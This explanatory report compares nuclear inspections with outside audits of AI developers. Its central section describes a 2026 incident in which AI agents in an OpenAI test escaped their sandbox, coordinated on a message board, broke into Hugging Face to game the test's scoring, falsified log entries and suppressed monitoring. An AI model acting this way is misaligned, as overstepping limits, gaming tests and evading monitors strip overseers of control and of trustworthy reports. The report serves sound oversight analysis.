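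A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals from a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, cut others and obstructed the cameras, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*. It then expelled the inspectors. The equipment made it impossible to take the rods secretly, but it could not stop a government that was willing to be seen taking them.

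### Iran's workshop, and the sites inspectors can't enter now

Inspections of declared sites can miss work done elsewhere, as Iran's early centrifuge program shows. Iranian engineers tested centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran through 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Iran had not declared the workshop, so IAEA inspectors had no reason to visit it. No frequency of visits to declared plants would have exposed it, because the inspection rate at the workshop itself was zero.

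In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified a large enrichment site at Natanz, and the IAEA's questions about it led the agency to the workshop. Iran had months of warning and renovated the building considerably before allowing sampling there in August 2003, but inspectors' swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium that didn't fit Iran's declarations. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported parts. That explanation later proved largely right for the highly enriched particles, but Iran also admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas.

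Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025. The protocol's 24-hour and two-hour notice rules therefore didn't bind Iran when access broke down.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by that November. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In the quarter before the board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They have not entered the bombed sites since the first strikes.

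The main concern is uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to that level on 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity in this form. The IAEA doesn't know how much remains or where it is. It also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the attacks began.

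IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that Iran had a "legal obligation" to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November, the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency can't demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

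According to Savage Minds' blog post *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026), Iran also argues that inspections during the war would help its enemies choose targets. The post adds that the IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, over Chinese and Russian objections. Iran has hidden nuclear work before, so its reasons deserve some scepticism, but a country that has just been bombed has a motive to conceal where its uranium is. Managed access lets a state hide the shape of a centrifuge under a sheet, but it can't easily resolve this problem because inspectors can't weigh a stockpile without learning where it is.

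Libnanews points out that the lack of access does not prove Iran has diverted anything. But the longer it lasts, the less inspectors can establish from the old records. If they return and find only 400 kilograms, they won't be able to tell from the accounts whether the bombing scattered the other 40.9 kilograms or somebody took them.

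## OpenAI's 2026 incidents: test environments meant to be isolated

Inspectors at an enrichment plant check the operator's claims about where its uranium is. AI developers similarly claim that the environments in which they test their most capable models are isolated. In July 2026, this claim proved wrong at OpenAI. AI agents, which are models that can run programs on a computer, reached the internet from a test environment that should have kept them off it. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

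OpenAI had built and tested this isolation, so the control was implemented as well as documented. Part of the protection failed because of software flaws that nobody knew about. The company's best monitoring did not cover the tests run in these environments, and staff who saw early warnings let the tests continue. An outside reviewer would have needed different evidence to find each of these faults.

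### What OpenAI had in place

The tests measured how well models can break into computers. In its *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it runs them in a "sandbox", an environment isolated from its own infrastructure and from the internet. OpenAI switches off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, because a test with the filters on would understate what a model can do. It therefore had to rely on the isolation to prevent the harm that the filters prevent when ordinary customers use the models.

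The isolation was incomplete. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed software to work with, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and passed them on to the agents.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged suspicious plans. They covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the monitors did not run on the tests in this incident.

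OpenAI published these descriptions after the break-in. They are its own account of what it had built, and they may differ from what it had told the public earlier. California's attorney general has since sued over the earlier statements.

### Warnings before the break-in

Agents had been getting round the isolation for weeks. They left notes for one another in the package service, and some used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's own timeline shows that staff came across the problem repeatedly.

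| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to a test; on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
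| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known route and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

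The responders of 27 June had also identified the message board, so two groups at OpenAI knew about it before the repairs of early July. This information did not reach the people who decided that the tests could resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the technical report as an admission that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

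On 8 July agents found another way out through the same service. By 13 July they had run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

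The test was partly the cause. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass without solving the tasks.

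### Would the documents have shown it?

A reviewer who read OpenAI's policies in early May would have learned that the company tested dangerous models in isolation. The policies described the design accurately but contained nothing about the flaws in the package service, which its developer didn't know about either.

Other documents could have revealed more. A network diagram would have shown that many supposedly separate tests shared one service, and even one set of credentials, and that this service could reach the internet. A careful reviewer might have asked what would happen if an agent took control of that service, although the question is easier to think of now than it was in May. Comparing a list of all running tests with a list of what the monitors covered would have shown that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in the riskiest tests. The monitoring had the same weakness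 as a SOC 2 report whose system description leaves out the research computers.

A reviewer would have needed incident records, or an interview with the team that saw the agents in May, to learn that staff were continuing despite warnings. Those records existed for only 46 days before the damage, from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the package service, to 11 July, when they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. By the formula for random inspections, the chance of at least one visit in that period would have been 40% with four visits a year and 78% with 12. With visits on a fixed date every three months, it would have been about 50%. Advance notice would have made little difference unless staff had hidden the records.

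METR had examined OpenAI twice in the months before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first examination, a pilot exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the risks of agents used inside AI companies. The second was an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the break-in. METR (2026) published it on 26 June, the same day that agents in one of OpenAI's tests took administrator control of the package service.

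For the June evaluation, METR received access to the model, its raw reasoning, a setup guide and updated written answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Tests of a model reveal little about the environment its developer runs it in. A questionnaire can cover that environment, but the answers are limited by what the people writing them know. If METR had asked that June whether agents could communicate across tests, a manager could sincerely have said no.

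In principle, trying to break out of the sandbox would have given the strongest evidence of whether it was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and found it sound. A reviewer who repeated those tests would presumably have got the same result, because the agents later combined flaws that the tests had missed. To find those flaws, a tester needed to be at least as good at breaking in as the models were. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly. It writes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees" once, because systems change quickly.

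Reading a sample of the agents' transcripts would have been simpler. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of theirs. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so a reviewer would have needed software like OpenAI's monitors to read them.

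OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' developers had never seen.

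### Outsiders with the logs

The gap came to light when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI recognised its own part in it four days after Hugging Face's announcement, when it found matching credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and later added that it had brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, as well as METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's resulting report is 37 pages long and the outside researchers' is 91.

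Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and added one of the seven questions. The effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The researchers could ask for data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of their work. METR states at the top of the report that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted.

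The researchers also tested whether the evidence was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Auditors of software firms can test a log for completeness in much the same way, which is a good defence against missing records when the audited organisation supplies them.

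It doesn't protect against false records, though. METR found entries that agents had falsified in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials and easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent successfully editing a log afterwards, but it couldn't rule this out. Like a factory auditor, an auditor of an AI developer has to consider whether staff may change the logs, but also whether the models under test can. The logs should therefore be stored somewhere the models can't reach.

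Because there was so much evidence, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. METR says that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and might have been deceptive without the researchers noticing. The researchers checked samples of its work by hand where they could. Having another company's model read some of the transcripts would have given a useful comparison.

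METR is also unusually frank about its incentives. It says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to return faces some of the pressure that a Gujarat auditor faced, even if the company pays no fee.

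According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would also have to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned repairs address them, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI's repairs include a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. So far outsiders know of this rule mainly from OpenAI's own description, so for them it is a documented control. A reviewer could test it by staging a harmless alert at an hour only the reviewer knows and timing the response.

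### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

A separate review came closer to an audit. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. These conditions address AI companies' worry, which Reuters had reported, that evaluators might take secrets to rivals.

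The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. "Production" means the systems that customers use, and the July break-in started in a research environment, so OpenAI's statement doesn't settle whether other weaknesses remain. The natural next step is for the same two researchers to try the faults again on the repaired system, which would take little effort because they already know how each one works. Testing confirmed the faults, but the repairs remain OpenAI's claim until somebody retests the system.

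Both sides arranged this review in advance, and it still found faults in how OpenAI had implemented its monitoring. One reason is that a company can't easily rewrite a large monitoring system to remove faults it doesn't know about. The researchers also assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so improvements OpenAI made during the review didn't change what they were examining. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to want the faults found, because the review began on the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. A company that hoped for a clean result might have given the researchers access to less code and fewer staff. The pilot didn't include an unannounced review for comparison, so it can't show whether one would have found more.

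Outsiders can learn much less from the pilot than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Customers of an ISO-certified firm similarly learn less from its audit than the firm does. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system.

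### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

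According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without knowing how many tests the company ran or what it counted as losing control, readers can't tell whether that is a high rate. The cases do suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not the only time the isolation or oversight failed.

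The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Courts may count violations differently, but if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, and the court order and the profits would matter far more.

California and OpenAI disagree most about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". In its technical report, OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities. Both can be true. OpenAI could not have predicted the particular flaw that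 agents used on 8 July, but agents had already taken over the same service once, and two groups of OpenAI staff had seen them communicating through it, so it was reasonable to expect that they might find another way to exploit it.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's complaint draws in part on the company's own disclosures, including one from early October that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

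Pusateri's point about other laboratories has some support. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Misconfiguration is a more ordinary failure than an unknown software flaw, and a reviewer may be able to find it by checking the live settings and trying to connect to outside systems before any model runs. A reviewer who read only the test plan would probably have missed it.

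OpenAI reports that an independent tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber test run in a controlled imitation of real networks. These cases make it harder to argue that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but they have little bearing on whether its public statements about its own testing were accurate, which is the question in the unfair competition claim.

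## Outside reviewers at AI developers: what each depth of access can detect

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied on tests of the model and written answers from OpenAI, so it was unlikely to reveal that agents were escaping from OpenAI's test environments. Reviewers would have needed incident records or a talk with the right engineer to learn that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits of AI developers by how much internal evidence the auditors see and how little they must take on trust. At higher levels, auditors can be more confident in their conclusion, whether or not it is favorable to the company.

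### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor sees and does | What this can detect | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests a model from outside, reads the company's written statements, interviews a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and other documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
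| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to a model's internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments; repeats some of the company's tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
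| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams, tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, regular unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if significant investment began soon. They called AAL-4 "infeasible today".

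An AAL-1 auditor can compare a company's documents with one another but not with what its staff do. If a public policy promises a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and the internal test plan leaves it out, the auditor can notice the omission. If the plan includes the test but staff abandoned it halfway, the auditor will probably read that they completed it.

Suppose a developer's policy is to test its most dangerous models only on computers with no internet connection. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy and asks a senior manager whether staff follow it. An AAL-2 auditor picks some past tests, examines their logs and interviews the engineers who ran them. If the developer ran 40 tests last year, two of them on connected computers, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 44% chance of picking at least one of those two (1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39)). Checking 20 raises the chance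 to 76%. If the developer picks the tests, the chance may be close to zero.

With AAL-3 access, an auditor could watch the network traffic of every test and read internal messages about safety as staff write them. Two groups at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor with this access could have learned about the board without knowing whom to ask.

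An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company might run a secret test on undeclared computers and edit the logs afterwards. The audit therefore needs logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, a reliable count of the company's computing power, and rewards for whistleblowers who report computers missing from the count. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control and suggest that governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Like the IAEA's inspectors, the auditors would look for undeclared sites as well as check declared ones.

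Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, alongside technology that does not yet exist. That makes sense if they are meant to defeat a determined fraud, but a spot check does not need new technology. An AAL-2 auditor could arrive without notice, pick a running test and check whether it could reach the internet. This would miss a secret data centre but catch the kind of carelessness that AAL-2 audits are supposed to find.

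Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have all since agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know what such work involves, but they also have an interest in persuading developers to accept deeper audits.

### Checking a developer against its own rules

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and the precautions they will take if they find them. In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with such policies. Outsiders can read these frameworks but can rarely tell whether the companies follow them.

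*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) compares ways for an outside reviewer to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The options cover who does the review, what information the reviewer gets, how the reviewer judges compliance, what becomes public, how the findings affect decisions about models, and when reviews happen. For each, the paper describes a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A company could be comprehensive about one and minimal about another. For example, a reviewer with full access who publishes nothing would help the company's managers but give customers no more reason to trust the company.

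Jonas Schuett proposes a different safeguard in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors are employees who check how well the company manages its risks, and they report to the board of directors instead of senior management. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. They don't need special permission to enter the building, and the company has less reason to fear that they will take its secrets to a rival. But managers can still gain influence over them, and the public usually doesn't see what they find.

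The two proposals could work together. An outside reviewer could recheck a random sample of the internal auditors' work and report how often the results agreed. This would take much less time than a full review, and outsiders could use the result to judge how far to rely on the rest of the internal auditors' work.

### How outsiders got inside

Outside evaluation of advanced AI began with much less access than AAL-2 requires. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that these tests should not be called audits. METR did all of the work under confidentiality agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and did not have the access needed for a proper evaluation.

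METR had more access by 2025, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft critique by its internal reviewers, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Because Anthropic supplied all of this evidence, the review was a good test of how carefully the company had reasoned but was poorly suited to detecting omissions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described outside assessments as evaluations of models.

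Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in May that without deeper access, governments and evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. After the Hugging Face attack, AI companies began to agree. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in Scientific American. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company.

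Two people familiar with the negotiations said that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. The evaluators had already set control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed.

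### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reported that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

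Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outsiders, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

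Anthropic says it wants to get to know new evaluators before giving them more freedom. That is reasonable for access to secrets, but less so for the right to publish. A new evaluator that finds something embarrassing has to ask the company for permission to disclose it, while hoping the company will move it up a tier.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that METR's six staff will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares METR with the examiners that regulators place permanently in the largest banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff. His objection applies most strongly to any claim that METR has checked the whole company. Six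 people can still check a few important controls well if they choose the controls themselves.

Payment creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators argue in their letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors promised METR about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore already meets one AAL-3 requirement, that funding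 must not come from the audited company, but it still depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it linked to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to some researchers and engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

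METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will work from saved checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at its tasks and the monitors' records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have also tentatively agreed on another, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring after the summer pilot, but haven't settled its scope.

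Transluce has about six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's tests of a model's behaviour are good enough and cover the right problems. A longer assessment, planned for early 2027, would also examine how the results affect decisions to release models.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. It will monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It will also publish some findings. This looks more like technical help than an audit. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

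Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
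4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

The third claim is hard to confirm because a single overlooked case would refute it. Suppose OpenAI's staff used its models in a million sessions, and Apollo checked a random 30,000 and found no subversion. Apollo could then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 100 cases in the million sessions. If Apollo's method recognises only half of the cases, up to about 200 could remain. Apollo will also see the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but that includes only what the monitors could already catch.

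The fourth claim therefore matters to the third. Apollo could plant realistic examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary sessions and count how many the monitors flag. The result would show how much to trust a record with no flagged subversion, at least for the kinds of subversion Apollo planted.

### Who may talk to whom, and who may say so

OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may speak with. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved.

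Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds a two-day gap in the monitor's log, it can report the failure. If it can't find the log, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

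Requiring some corroboration of what engineers say is sensible, since they can be mistaken or have a grievance, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as evidence either. But a financial auditor who can't confirm something may draw an unfavourable conclusion from that, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI audits when a company refuses access without a good reason. Apollo's terms let it report the gap, but readers then have to guess whether the company had something to hide.

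OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the summer pilot. Transluce is more restricted because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models are a serious concern, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

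Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but much of the article's criticism rests on the published terms.

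OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The access is probably deep, because METR will see far more of one training run than a typical outside evaluator does. The disagreement is mostly about breadth. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so OpenAI still lacks the kind of compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe.

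Some employees may also be afraid to talk. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says it is committed to embedded assessors. Whoever is right, an engineer who has heard both versions may decide it's safer to say nothing, as the miners at Upper Big Branch did.

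### What the companies want to keep secret

The companies' main argument for limits is that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. The concern is reasonable, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a single conversation about a training method could save a rival months of work. According to Reuters, measures under discussion have included assigning employees to observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

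METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small internal group can see. But METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target, so a developer can reasonably insist on keeping its most sensitive material on its own premises.

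Keeping information out of a report altogether is harder to justify. The details a company considers trade secrets can be the ones outsiders need to judge how dangerous a model is. If OpenAI had changed its rewards in a way that taught agents to cheat, a competitor might learn something from the description, but so would everyone trying to avoid the same mistake. A good compromise is to let evaluators see the material, publish their conclusion and dispute redactions openly. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to this, except on the subjects Anthropic has placed off limits.

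Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and says Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent Apollo's results. These rules protect against personal gain but not against the fear of losing access, which METR says influenced how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack.

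### Where the arrangements fall on the scale

Neither the companies nor the assessors seem to have assigned these arrangements an official AAL. The levels in the table are based on a comparison of the arrangements' reported terms with each level's requirements.

| Arrangement | Time and access | Contact with staff | Publication | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval | AAL-1 at most |
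| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, tests and safety documents | Selected researchers | Nothing about internal-only models | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 documents |
| METR at OpenAI | Detailed records of one training run | Not reported | OpenAI can redact confidential information | AAL-2 for that run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; models, data and monitors | Mainly people OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information | AAL-2 for four claims |
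| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-level access; no end date reported | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Between AAL-2 and AAL-3 |

METR's work at Anthropic falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to all models, because METR has no access to the models' architecture. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, authority to examine any decision, and an account of computing power that would expose an undisclosed training run. There is no sign yet of any of these.

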